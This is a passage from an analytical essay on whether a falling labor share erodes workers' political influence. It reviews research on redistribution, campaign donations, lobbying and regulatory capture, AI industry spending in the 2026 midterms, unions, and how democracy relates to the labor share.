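Net transfers are the benefits and public services a household receives minus the taxes it pays. The middle here is the fifth of ten income groups. In Elkjær and Iversen's model, a middle class that controls policy taxes the rich at the rate that benefits it most, after allowing for the economic cost of taxation. This rate does not depend on how rich the rich are. If the rich gained political power as they gained income, they should be able to push the rate down.

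The transfer rate averaged about 5% and stayed stable or rose slightly while inequality increased a lot. It had no clear relationship with inequality at the top or with how freely capital could move between countries. Left-wing parties transferred more to the middle when they governed. These years overlap with the fall in the labor share. If that fall had sharply reduced the middle's influence over taxes and spending, the transfer rate should probably have fallen too.

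Middle incomes can fall far behind top incomes even when the transfer rate is stable. Suppose a middle-income household earns 45 and receives net transfers of 5, while a household in the top tenth has a net income of 100, so the transfer rate is 5% of the top income. If the top income rises to 150 and the rate stays the same, transfers rise to 7.5. If the middle household still earns 45, its income rises by 5%, while the top household's rises by 50%.

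Elkjær and Iversen therefore also compared the growth of incomes after taxes, benefits and public services. In Europe, average income grew by 59% from the early 1980s to 2019, and growth for both the middle fifth and the bottom fifth was within 5 percentage points of that. In the United States, average income grew by 77% between 1980 and 2016, but the middle fifth gained 56% and the bottom fifth only 33%. The figure for the bottom fifth drops to 13% if most public goods are divided in proportion to income instead of equally.

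The book's editors see the trend differently. Their draft introduction, *The Political Puzzle of Rising Inequality* (Lupu and Pontusson 2023), treats governments' weak response to rising inequality as a puzzle to explain, and the book's description refers to three decades of falling or stagnating redistribution. Elkjær and Iversen attribute the disagreement partly to covering a longer period and more countries, and partly to counting services such as schools and health care. The editors object that no one can fully verify the assumptions needed to divide the value of these services between households. Elkjær and Iversen reply that leaving services out hardly changes the trends.

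The political scientist Larry Bartels challenged the earlier study of 21 democracies. When he added a measure of which parties had governed, the model fit the data much better and the apparent influence of middle-income preferences disappeared. Elkjær and Iversen reply that the middle class still stands out when they use Bartels's preferred model.

A more basic limit is that their transfer data measure who benefits rather than who has influence. The middle class might keep receiving transfers because officials think health care and pensions are good policy or established programs are hard to cut. Elkjær and Iversen respond that governments have had to keep rewriting taxes and benefits as the economy changed, so inertia alone would not have kept the rate stable. Their evidence is therefore a reasonable argument that the middle class in Europe has not lost a large amount of power. It is much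 less reassuring about the poor, who in their account depend on the middle class wanting insurance against becoming poor.

### Whether responsiveness has fallen

The early-sign argument holds only if responsiveness to ordinary people fell as workers lost leverage. The record is too short and too mixed to show such a trend.

The closest thing to evidence of a decline comes from Mathisen and colleagues, who compared policies before 1998 with those from 1998 onward. In the earlier period, right-leaning governments responded mainly to the affluent on economic and welfare issues, while left-leaning governments responded equally to people with low and middle incomes. In the later period, the two kinds of government no longer differed, and both favored the affluent. On other issues, left-leaning governments seemed to favor the affluent less than before, though this change could be due to chance.

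Some of the change on economic issues may come from differences in which countries the data cover. The earlier period covers only the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, while a quarter of the later sample comes from Germany, which has the largest estimated advantage for the affluent. The estimates also have the problems described above, because they use the preference gap as a variable.

If the change is real, it could have several causes. Mathisen and colleagues connect it with social democratic parties moving toward the political center in the 1990s, and with more left-wing candidates coming from professional backgrounds. Weaker unions and a shrinking industrial workforce may have encouraged both, which would fit the early-sign argument. But parties could also have moved because they changed their minds about economics or wanted middle-class votes, and the comparison is not enough to distinguish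 between these explanations.

In the United States, the best-known changes in responsiveness happened too quickly for the labor share to explain. Gilens found unusually strong responsiveness to the affluent, the middle class and the poor in George W. Bush's first term. In The American Prospect, he cited tax cuts, education reform and a Medicare drug benefit, which were popular with both high- and low-income Americans. He wrote that responsiveness to the public "plummeted" after Republicans gained unified control of the federal government, which he dates to 2004.

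The period of strong responsiveness fell within the steep drop in the US labor share from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, the opposite of what the early-sign argument predicts. A few years are not enough to refute that argument, since a loss of leverage might take decades to affect policy. Bartels also questions the high point in *Muddled Majority*, where he accepts Gilens's general findings but writes of Bush's first term that "there is less to it than meets the eye".

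Bartels found that US senators between 1989 and 1995 responded most to the affluent and not at all to the poor. According to Elkjær and Klitgaard, researchers who applied the same approach to other periods got mixed results. One of these studies corrected how Bartels had weighted the survey data and could not reproduce his finding with new data, because the income groups' opinions were too similar. Differences between such studies are therefore weak evidence of whether the Senate itself changed.

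The trend in participation is clearer. *Political Inequality*, a 2023 working paper from the World Inequality Database, finds that the turnout gap between rich and poor has grown and attributes this to poor people seeing less and less benefit in voting. That perception may be correct, but it is weak evidence that governments have become less responsive to poor people. The European data suggest that unequal turnout explains very little of the difference in how often rich and poor people get the policies they want.

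A slow decline would be hard to detect even with good data. Sweden has the largest dataset of the four northern European countries, with 844 policies over 52 years. Dividing it into four equal periods would roughly double the margin of error of each estimate. The advantage of the affluent over the middle would then have to change by about 0.9 between two periods to be distinguishable from chance. That is roughly the entire advantage estimated under governments without left-wing parties. A smaller decline could easily go unnoticed, even if it mattered a great deal to the people affected.

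## How wealth becomes political influence

Studies that match polls with policy can't show how the affluent get their way, if they do. Lindqvist and colleagues found that votes and party choice explain almost none of the gap in responsiveness between income groups in Europe, and suggested lobbying after elections as one possible cause. Money could also buy donors time with legislators, keep a proposal from being considered, or influence governments that fear losing private investment. The evidence is strongest for access to legislators and much weaker for the rest.

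### Campaign money and access

It is hard to test whether donations change what legislators do, because donors choose whom to support. If a solar company gives to legislators who already support solar power, their votes will match its donations even if the money changed nothing. If it gives only to doubters and persuades some of them, the recipients as a group may still vote for solar power less often than legislators who already supported it. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* cites a review in which more than three quarters of the research on campaign finance was inconclusive or suggested the opposite effect.

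They avoided the problem with a randomized experiment in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, wanted members of the US House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. It asked 191 congressional offices, all of the same party, to meet with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar offices and picked one from each group at random. The email to that office called the visitors donors, while the other two offices received the same email except that it called the visitors constituents.

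| Who agreed to meet the group | Visitors described as donors | Visitors described as constituents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including those two | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The donors got no more meetings than the constituents, but the people they met were more senior. Since chance decided which offices learned about the donations, shared ideology can't explain the difference. The top row comes from only about 8 offices out of 64 and 3 out of 127, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It may be larger for big donors, because the emails differed by only a few words and did not say that the visitors had given to that particular legislator, whereas a major donor may hand over a check in person.

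Access to legislators may not change policy. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the experiment, the same share in both groups, and Congress never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman accept that their results provide little evidence about legislation. The offices may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that officials favored donors (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). But officials are legally required to answer such requests, so they have less room to favor donors than a member of Congress deciding whom to meet.

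Groups want access mainly for the influence it can bring. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, which uses records of foreign lobbying, access gives groups a chance to influence how legislators draft bills and revise them in committee. Studies that compare polls with policy mostly miss influence over such details.

### Lobbying and the test for capture

Companies can also influence policy without donating, by supplying busy officials with information and arguments. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $5 a year and brings five companies $100 million each. A company can spend $10 million defending the rule and still gain $90 million, while a household has little reason to spend an afternoon opposing it to save $5. Regulators therefore hear much more from the companies. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai, 2019) lists other means of influence,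 including the threat of lawsuits and the "revolving door", the movement of staff between agencies and the companies they regulate.

Some of the best causal evidence on lobbying concerns lobbyists who once worked for a US senator. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by about 24% when the senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients had apparently been paying for the connection. That doesn't prove that the connection changed policy, since clients may have overpaid for it.

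Regulation that benefits an industry is not necessarily captured. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the repeated directing of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, by the intent and action of the industry itself. To establish it, they argue, a researcher should:

1. State what the public interest is, in a way that others could show to be wrong.
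2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between US states and what they could charge, comes closest to passing. The public interest here might be safe flights at the lowest fares that airlines can sustain. Critics could refute that account by showing, for example, that competition made flying dangerous. Policy had clearly moved away from this public interest. The Board admitted no new major airline for decades, and airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside its control, charged much less for similar distances. Established airlines also opposed newcomers' applications, and in the early 1970s several asked for and got the Board's approval of agreements to cut flights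 on routes they shared.

Even here, Carpenter and Moss see some reason to question the evidence. Wallach's review in The New Rambler, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, suggests that probably no case would pass the test without controversy. The Board's history also shows that elected representatives can undo capture, since Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 even though most airlines objected.

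The US limits on cotton dust in textile mills fail the test. The textile industry fought the rule, which protected workers from lung disease, up to the Supreme Court and lost in 1981. The economist Kip Viscusi wrote in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the rule once they complied, presumably because the cost of compliance kept out new competitors. But his observation does not show that the industry brought the rule about or that the rule had moved away from protecting workers. The rule could have lasted because the public supported it or because US laws are hard to change.

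Evidence of intent also doesn't prove by itself that an industry captured its regulator. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to try to abolish the new railroad commission because the railroads could make use of it and it would come to share their views. The letter shows only what one lawyer predicted, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof of capture.

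The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, is a disputed case of capture. *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017) describes the oil industry as having long exploited a weak agency. But the agency also collected oil revenue from the companies it regulated, and *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) considers whether this dual role made the accident more likely. If the agency went easy on drilling because the government wanted the revenue, that would be a failure, but not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

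The test has weaknesses. Engstrom (2013) points out that people can present almost any policy as serving the public interest. Carpenter suggests on the economics site ProMarket measuring the public interest by the laws Congress has passed, but that would miss cases where an industry helped write the law. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent means overlooking some capture. They consider this the smaller error because commentators tend to see capture behind almost every regulatory failure.

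They also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation, from strong capture, where it doesn't. If a safety rule could bring net benefits of 100, capture is weak when industry pressure cuts them to 40 and strong when it cuts them to −10. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common and strong capture is not. If so, industries often take some of the value of public policy without controlling it.

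### Keeping proposals off the agenda

A company that dislikes a tax does best if no one proposes it. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz argued that the powerful can keep disputes from starting as well as win them. A committee chair can refuse to schedule a hearing, or a mayor can drop an idea to avoid a fight with the city's main employer.

Keeping proposals off the agenda can make a government look more responsive than it is. Suppose the public wants 100 changes, and committee chairs keep the 50 that large donors dislike most from coming to a vote. Pollsters ask about only the other 50, of which the government adopts 30. Researchers will conclude that people get 60% of the changes they want, although the true figure is 30%.

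Crenson's classic study, *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), compares two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several large employers, adopted air pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which US Steel dominated, did not do so until 1962. Crenson found that the company had done very little to oppose controls openly, and he argued that its reputation for power had been enough to keep the issue from coming up.

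This is plausible but hard to verify. If a city does nothing about pollution, the record looks much the same whether people were afraid of the company or cared more about jobs. Two cities can also differ in many other ways. Gary would fail Carpenter and Moss's test even if Crenson is right, because the test requires the industry to have acted.

### Dependence on private investment

Governments may also give way to owners because they need owners to invest. Lindblom's *The Market as Prison* (1982) describes how this could happen without companies lobbying or even trying to influence policy. A government announces a higher tax on profits or a costly regulation, and companies invest less because they expect to earn less. Unemployment rises and voters blame the government, so it backs down, and the next government doesn't propose similar measures.

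The pressure should be greater if capital can move abroad. If a project at home earns 10% before tax and investors can get 8% after tax in another country, the project is still worth funding at a tax of up to 20%. A tax of 30% would leave investors with 7%, so they would invest abroad instead.

France is the usual example of investors pushing a government to reverse its policies. François Mitterrand's government came to power in 1981, raised wages and benefits, and nationalized banks and large companies. Money left the country, the government devalued the franc three times, and in 1983 it turned to austerity. But France also had a growing trade deficit and had committed to keeping the franc within a European exchange-rate system, so one can't attribute the whole reversal to investors.

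Governments can avoid some of this pressure by designing taxes well. Suppose a company invests 100 in a project that returns 110, and the government taxes profits at 30% but lets the company deduct the full investment immediately. The deduction saves the company 30, so it puts in 70 of its own money. After tax it keeps 77 of the 110, still a 10% return. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) concluded in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* that, with the right policies, governments can redistribute a great deal without discouraging investment. However, owners who expect a tax increase may cut investment before it arrives, which could be enough to deter a government facing an election.

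Iversen and Soskice, in *Democracy and Prosperity* (2019), make the more basic objection that the most advanced companies are not very mobile. Much of their expertise lies with skilled employees who work together and live near one another, close to universities and specialized suppliers. A software company can move its legal headquarters on paper, but it can't easily move thousands of engineers and their families. Governments can therefore tax and regulate these companies, and skilled voters reward parties that manage the advanced economy well.

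The evidence is mixed. Elkjær and Iversen found no clear relationship between capital mobility and transfers to the middle class, which supports this reply. The large cuts in corporate tax rates since the 1980s fit the older view better, although many governments removed deductions at the same time, so companies' taxes fell by less than the rates did.

The reply depends on companies continuing to need skilled workers. If AI systems could do the engineers' work, a company would lose its main reason to stay where the engineers live. It would still need data centers, which are hard to move once built, but it could choose among many places before building them and would need few people to run them. Iversen and Soskice give a reason to doubt that democracies have already lost much of their power over business, but if their explanation is right, AI could weaken that power.

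### What the very rich want

Ordinary polls reach almost none of the people with the most money to spend on politics. The Chicago-area survey that Enns compared with general polls reached some of them. Page, Bartels and Seawright conducted it among a small group of people whose average wealth was $14 million (*Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*, 2013). The respondents considered the federal debt the country's most important problem and, unlike the public, favored cutting many programs, including Social Security and health care (Bartels, *The Very Rich are Different From You and Me*, The Monkey Cage, 2013). Only 17% thought the government should redistribute wealth to reduce inequality, compared with 53% of the public, according to The Society Pages. Respondents worth $40 million or more differed from the public even more than the others did.

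In a survey of wealthy people described in *The 1% aren't like the rest of us* (Page and Bartels, 2013), two thirds of respondents had given money to politics. The average gift was $4,633, or about 0.03% of their average wealth. Page and Bartels stress that the sample was small and came from a single metropolitan area, and that a national follow-up is needed. The survey also can't show that the rich bring about the policies they favor.

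Billionaires are even harder to interview. In *A Welcome New Twist on America's Tax Future*, Page says his team instead collected everything it could find online about the public statements and political actions of the 100 richest Americans. *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (Page, Seawright and Lacombe, 2018) reports that almost none of them spoke publicly about Social Security policy over ten years, though many gave to politicians who wanted to cut it. Their silence makes intent hard to establish, since someone who gives to a party because of its tax policy also helps advance its other policies.

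Rich donors can have more influence by pooling their money. In *The Koch Network and Republican Party Extremism*, Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez (2016) describe a network of organizations around the brothers Charles and David Koch that raised money from hundreds of wealthy donors and kept paid political staff in most states. They argue that the network pulled Republican politicians to the right on economic policy. It probably had some effect, but Republican voters and activists were changing over the same years, and the network's influence is difficult to separate from theirs.

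### Whether a higher capital share means more political money

If owners of capital receive a larger share of national income, most of the gain goes to a small part of the population. According to Federal Reserve data, the wealthiest tenth of US households own close to 90% of the corporate shares and mutual funds that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%. Pension funds spread some capital income more widely, but it remains concentrated.

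Groups independent of the candidates spent over $1 billion on US elections in 2012, more than twice as much as in 2008, as Kalla and Broockman note. In 2026 they spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races alone, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), which uses federal filings. After inflation, that is still more than double the 2012 figure, even though 2012 included a presidential election. The 25 largest individual donors gave these groups at least $1.03 billion, $849 million of it to support the Republican side.

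But this spending didn't follow the labor share closely. Independent spending rose sharply in the decade after the Great Recession, when the US labor share was fairly stable. A change in the law better explains the timing. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed companies and other independent groups to spend unlimited amounts on elections.

Owners already had plenty of money for politics before the labor share fell. Candidates and independent groups raised or spent about $7 billion on the 2026 congressional races. In an economy of more than $30 trillion, one percentage point of national income is over $300 billion a year. The capital share therefore doesn't seem to limit political spending. The law, and whether donors think their money works, probably matter more. The concentration of wealth may matter too, because one person with $100 billion can decide to spend $200 million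 on an election much more easily than a million shareholders can agree to.

More political money also does not necessarily mean more influence. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Does Rising Income Inequality Threaten Democracy?* argues that the influence of the affluent on major policies has not grown with inequality, since spending on welfare programs and the tax burden on the wealthy both rose. This is weak evidence about influence, because welfare spending also rises when more people qualify for help, and the rich pay more tax when they earn more. However, no one has shown that a falling labor share increased owners' influence through political spending.

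### The AI industry in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry's first large election campaign shows how hard it is to judge what political money achieves. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million of AI money on 68 congressional seats (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). Of this, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than that to affiliated political groups, over $180 million in total, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The Center campaigns for stricter election-finance laws and regards the donations as an attempt to buy policy.

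The donors wanted different policies. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Overriding state laws would also be a form of agenda control, since it would stop state legislatures from deciding the question.

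The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost even though Public First spent more. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it isn't clear that Leading the Future gained much on policy.

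The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Among candidates in those races, they spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost despite more than $4 million in support. Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

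The money may have had an effect even in these losses. Democrats won control of Congress, and Graham might have lost by more without the help. A high win rate wouldn't prove that the money worked, either. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network reported a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the network had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed candidates who lost.

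Super PACs can also influence legislators who never face their ads. A state legislator who watched $8.1 million go into defeating Bores may decide not to write an AI bill. But they may also have noticed that Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. White thinks much of the crypto industry's leverage came from fear, and that its defeats have weakened it. Congress's votes on overriding state AI laws will be better evidence of the AI industry's influence than the number of seats its candidates won.

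On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Ordinary people could still refuse something the industry needed, at least where they could vote on it directly. The donors may now turn to less visible methods. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). If AI companies shift more of their effort to lobbying, election results will be an even poorer measure of their influence.

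## Whether workers' economic position determines their political weight

The evidence on political money is mostly about owners, but the early-sign argument also includes the claim that workers lose political weight as their share of income falls. Even if the labor share and responsiveness to workers had clearly fallen together, the pattern would have at least three possible explanations. Workers could have lost influence because they lost economic leverage. Governments that were already less responsive to workers could have adopted policies that lowered the labor share, as the research on corporate tax cuts suggests. Or something else, such as the decline of unions, could have reduced both workers' pay and their influence.

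The early-sign argument holds only if workers lost economic leverage before they lost political influence. If they lost political influence first, the low labor share is a symptom of that loss, and raising it by other means might not restore their influence. If the decline of unions caused both losses, a fall in the labor share that left unions intact might do workers little political harm. The evidence that politics affects the labor share, and that unions affect politics, is much stronger than the evidence that a lower labor share weakens workers politically.

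### Democracy and the labor share

Rodrik found in *Democracies Pay Higher Wages* (1998) that workers earn more in democracies than in equally productive dictatorships. He estimated that average wages in a country like Mexico would be 10% to 30% higher if it were as democratic as the United States. Because the comparison holds productivity constant, higher wages imply a higher labor share. With output unchanged, a 10% to 30% wage increase would raise a labor share of 41% to between 45% and 53%.

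Later researchers studied the labor share directly. Guerriero (2019), in *Democracy and the Labor Share of Income*, used data on 112 countries from 1970 to 2015 and found a higher labor share in democracies. Brown (2023), in *Democracy, Labor's Share of Income, and Labor Supply*, found the same in 119 countries between 1950 and 2017. According to *Do Democracies Pay Higher Wages?* (Alvarez Barreno 2025), Guerriero's estimates imply that going from absolute dictatorship to full democracy raises the labor share by 14 to 34 percentage points. Even the low end is larger than the postwar fall in the US labor share on any of Karabarbounis's six definitions.

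An effect this large is hard to believe. Guerriero notes that labor shares differ much more between countries than they change within them, so the estimates mostly compare countries that differ in many other ways, such as how much oil they produce. Suppose two countries both have a labor share of 60% outside the oil industry, but one has no oil and the other gets half its output from oil, with only 10% of that half going to workers. The oil producer's overall labor share is 35%, which is 25 points lower for reasons unrelated to how it is governed. Saudi Arabia, Iran, Gabon and Azerbaijan all have low democracy scores and low labor shares in Alvarez Barreno's data, and all export oil.

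Market institutions could also explain part of the gap in labor share between democracies and dictatorships. *Capitalism and Labor Shares* (2013), a study of up to 93 countries, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an index of economic freedom goes with a labor share about 4.3 points higher, after controlling for union density. In the decades after the Second World War, democracies scored 1.2 points higher on this index than dictatorships (Boix, *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, 2023), a difference of about one standard deviation. A researcher who compares democracies with dictatorships is therefore also comparing freer markets with more controlled ones.

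Causation could also run the other way, if countries where workers receive a larger share of income are more likely to become or remain democratic. Guerriero tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how democratic a country is but has no other connection with its labor share. Such factors are hard to find because most of the history that made some countries democratic also shaped their economies.

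Following the same countries over time avoids some of these problems. In an unfinished draft, Alvarez Barreno compares labor shares in countries that introduced universal suffrage with those in countries that had not yet done so. Labor shares in the two groups moved in parallel before the reform. The labor share then began to rise in the countries that adopted it, and was 3 to 6 points higher 10 to 20 years later. This estimate is more believable than a gap of 14 to 34 points, partly because permanent differences between countries, such as oil reserves, can't produce it.

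The higher labor share associated with universal suffrage may not be an effect of voting. The data start in 1950, when most of today's rich democracies already had universal suffrage, so the result depends on countries that adopted it later. Many of these were African colonies where everyone got the vote in about 1957, shortly before independence. The end of colonial rule also changed who owned land and mines, who could organize and who worked for the government, and any of these changes could have raised the labor share.

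The labor share has fallen in rich countries since the 1980s even though they remained democracies, so none of this can easily explain the decline. Differences among democracies might explain some of it. Rockey and Makris (2011), in *Which Democracies Pay Higher Wages?*, find lower labor shares in presidential systems than in parliamentary ones, though most countries rarely switch between the two.

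Alvarez Barreno thinks the labor share depends on how much people take part in politics and civic groups, since participation helps workers organize. Singapore and Taiwan had almost the same average score for electoral democracy between 1960 and 2019, but Taiwan scored higher on participation and had a labor share of 73%, compared with 43% in Singapore. If that explanation is right, a decline in participation could lower the labor share without any change of regime. But pairs of countries that fit a theory are easy to find, and Rwanda has a labor share of 76% even though it scores lower on electoral democracy than Azerbaijan.

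### How political weight could set the labor share

Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, give a theoretical reason to expect politics to affect the labor share. In their model, a society chooses how much to automate, and each household prefers the amount that maximizes its income. Automation raises productivity up to a point but shifts income from wages to profits, so a household's preference depends on how much of its income comes from each.

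In this invented example, every household earns the average wage. The typical household has a fifth of the average wealth and receives a fifth of the average profit, while a wealthy household gets five times the average of both.

| Amount of automation | Output per household | Average wage | Average profit | Income of the typical household | Income of the wealthy household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
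| A little | 100 | 60 | 40 | 68 | 260 |
| Some | 106 | 58 | 48 | 67.6 | 298 |
| A lot | 104 | 50 | 54 | 60.8 | 320 |

If each person has one vote, the typical household chooses a little automation, and the labor share is 60%. A competitive market leads to the amount of automation that maximizes output, with a labor share of about 55%. If each dollar has one vote, the wealthy household chooses a lot of automation, which lowers the labor share to 48% and output below the market level. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, each household's income would equal output per household, so all of them would vote for the amount of automation that maximizes output. The disagreement therefore comes entirely from the concentration of wealth, and Jacobs and Zamparelli find that the choices of the two kinds of government differ more as wealth becomes more concentrated.

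In this model, output under democracy is below its maximum, but the democratic choice is not necessarily a mistake. Jacobs and Zamparelli also find that, under plausible conditions, the market leads to more automation than is best for social welfare. When they fit the model to US data, changing who decides has a large effect on the labor share.

If a real country moved partway from one person, one vote toward one dollar, one vote, ordinary people would lose political influence first, and the labor share would fall along with it. A falling labor share could also come first and reduce their influence, or each change could reinforce the other, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A comparison of fixed voting rules can't show whether automation would itself shift power from voters to owners.

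### Unions and representation

Research on unions comes closer to testing whether workers' economic position affects what governments do. *Reducing Unequal Representation* (Becher and Stegmueller, 2020) studies the US House of Representatives, whose districts vary widely in local union strength. It uses a survey of 223,000 people to estimate the views of the richest and poorest thirds of each district on 27 bills, including a minimum wage increase and the Affordable Care Act, and compares those views with how their representative voted between 2005 and 2012.

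In a 2019 version of the article, Becher and Stegmueller report that a one-standard-deviation rise in support among the rich made a yes vote 13.6 percentage points more likely. The same rise among the poor made it only 1.6 points more likely, which could be due to chance. But the gap was much smaller where unions had more members. A one-standard-deviation increase in union membership raised responsiveness to the poor by about 6 to 8 points.

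Districts with strong unions might have had more responsive politicians for other reasons. Becher and Stegmueller therefore used the location of mines and steel plants in 1950 to predict union membership half a century later. Almost all of these workplaces had unions at the time, even in regions hostile to organized labor, and unions spread from them to other local employers. Geology largely determined where the mines were, so local political attitudes should have had little effect on their location. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in membership raises responsiveness to the poor by 7.6 points and lowers responsiveness to the rich by 5.2. Together, these changes are slightly larger than the average gap in responsiveness between the two groups.

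The 1.6-point figure for the poor is weak evidence that representatives ignore them, because it comes from a model that, like Gilens and Page's, estimates the influence of different groups jointly. Comparing districts with strong and weak unions is more reliable, since polling errors are probably similar in both.

A bigger question is whether strong unions make legislators listen to poorer constituents or mainly change who wins the seat. Strong unions make a district more likely to elect a Democrat, and on many of these bills poorer constituents were closer than richer ones to the Democratic position. A Democrat who always followed the party line and ignored local opinion would therefore seem more responsive to the poor. Unions would still have helped poorer people get policies they wanted. However, the effect was larger on bills where the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, had already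 taken a position, which suggests that unions' own political activity matters.

State right-to-work laws, which let workers opt out of paying a union that still bargains for them, offer another test. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) compares neighboring counties across state borders between 1980 and 2016, where only one of the two states had such a law in force. Most of the evidence comes from seven states that adopted a law during this period, including Michigan, Wisconsin and Oklahoma.

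The neighboring counties had similar populations, and their voting had not been diverging before the laws passed. Afterwards, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 3.5 points lower in the right-to-work counties than it would otherwise have been, and turnout was 2 points lower. The results changed little when Feigenbaum and colleagues controlled for strict voter identification laws, which some of the same states adopted.

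In states with the new laws, unions had less money and fewer people for campaigning. Workers outside professional and managerial jobs became 11 percentage points less likely to report that anyone had talked to them about registering or voting, while professionals and managers showed no clear change. These states also elected fewer legislators from working-class backgrounds, and their policies moved to the right, including on the minimum wage.

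The evidence on votes is much stronger than the evidence on policy. Researchers can estimate a right-to-work law's effect on voting by comparing neighboring counties across a state border, but states make most of the relevant policies, so estimating the effect on policy requires comparing whole states. A state that passes a right-to-work law has usually just elected a more conservative legislature, which might have changed the minimum wage anyway. The results also concern the direction of policy, and a move to the right is a loss of responsiveness only if voters did not want it.

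These studies support the idea that workers' organization affects their political weight, but they provide much less evidence about the labor share. Right-to-work laws changed elections without reducing employers' need for workers, and Feigenbaum and colleagues note that studies of the laws' effects on wages and jobs have conflicting results. In principle, then, workers could lose political influence while keeping their share of income, or keep their influence as their share fell if they stayed organized. The European evidence is less clear because Persson and Sundell's test of union density was inconclusive.

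Organization and leverage are partly linked, however. When a company automates a unionized factory, it needs fewer workers, and the union loses dues and volunteers. According to an essay in Boston Review, the decline of unions in the United States also made it easier for Republicans to win elections on issues other than pay, and they used these victories to pass right-to-work laws that weakened unions further. Some politicians have wanted this result. In 1947, when Congress was debating whether to let states pass such laws, Texas senator Wilbert Lee O'Daniel complained that compulsory union membership gave union leaders money to defeat their opponents in Congress.

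### The capital share and the survival of democracy

A higher capital share might also threaten democracy itself. In *Inequality and Democracy* (2009), Houle measured inequality by the capital share and found that inequality makes democracies more likely to become dictatorships but has no net effect on whether dictatorships become democratic.

Houle explains the difference by pointing out that inequality has two opposite effects in a dictatorship. It gives poor people more to gain from democracy, because they could vote to tax the rich, but it gives the rich more reason to resist. The usual argument about democracies is that the rich have more to gain from a coup when they own more of what voters could tax.

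Researchers disagree about whether inequality weakens democracy. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) found that income inequality was one of the strongest predictors of elected governments gradually weakening democratic institutions, and they consider reverse causation unlikely. Houle, in an article on ethnic inequality, wrote that most researchers agree that inequality makes democracies less stable. But Ansell and Samuels (2018) conclude that inequality does not put pressure on the quality of democracy, and Haggard and Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change*, describe the evidence on inequality and types of government as mixed. The blog post *Does inequality undermine democracy?* cites a 2015 study that accounted more carefully for the direction of causation and found that inequality had almost no effect on how democratic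 countries are.

These results do not all conflict, because inequality could make democratic collapse more likely without changing how democratic the average country is. The studies also use different measures. Income inequality between households can grow because top salaries rise, with no change in the capital share, so Rau and Stokes's result does not directly confirm Houle's.

Even if Houle is right, the mechanism is quite different from the one in the early-sign argument. Owners who turn against democracy because they fear redistribution must believe that ordinary voters still have power. If voters had already lost their influence along with their leverage, owners would have much less reason to overthrow democracy. A high capital share could therefore endanger democracy because workers have little income but enough votes to force redistribution. That would still worry anyone who expects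 AI to raise the capital share, but it is not evidence that democracies gradually stop responding to workers as their economic importance declines.

### Which kinds of work have supported democracy

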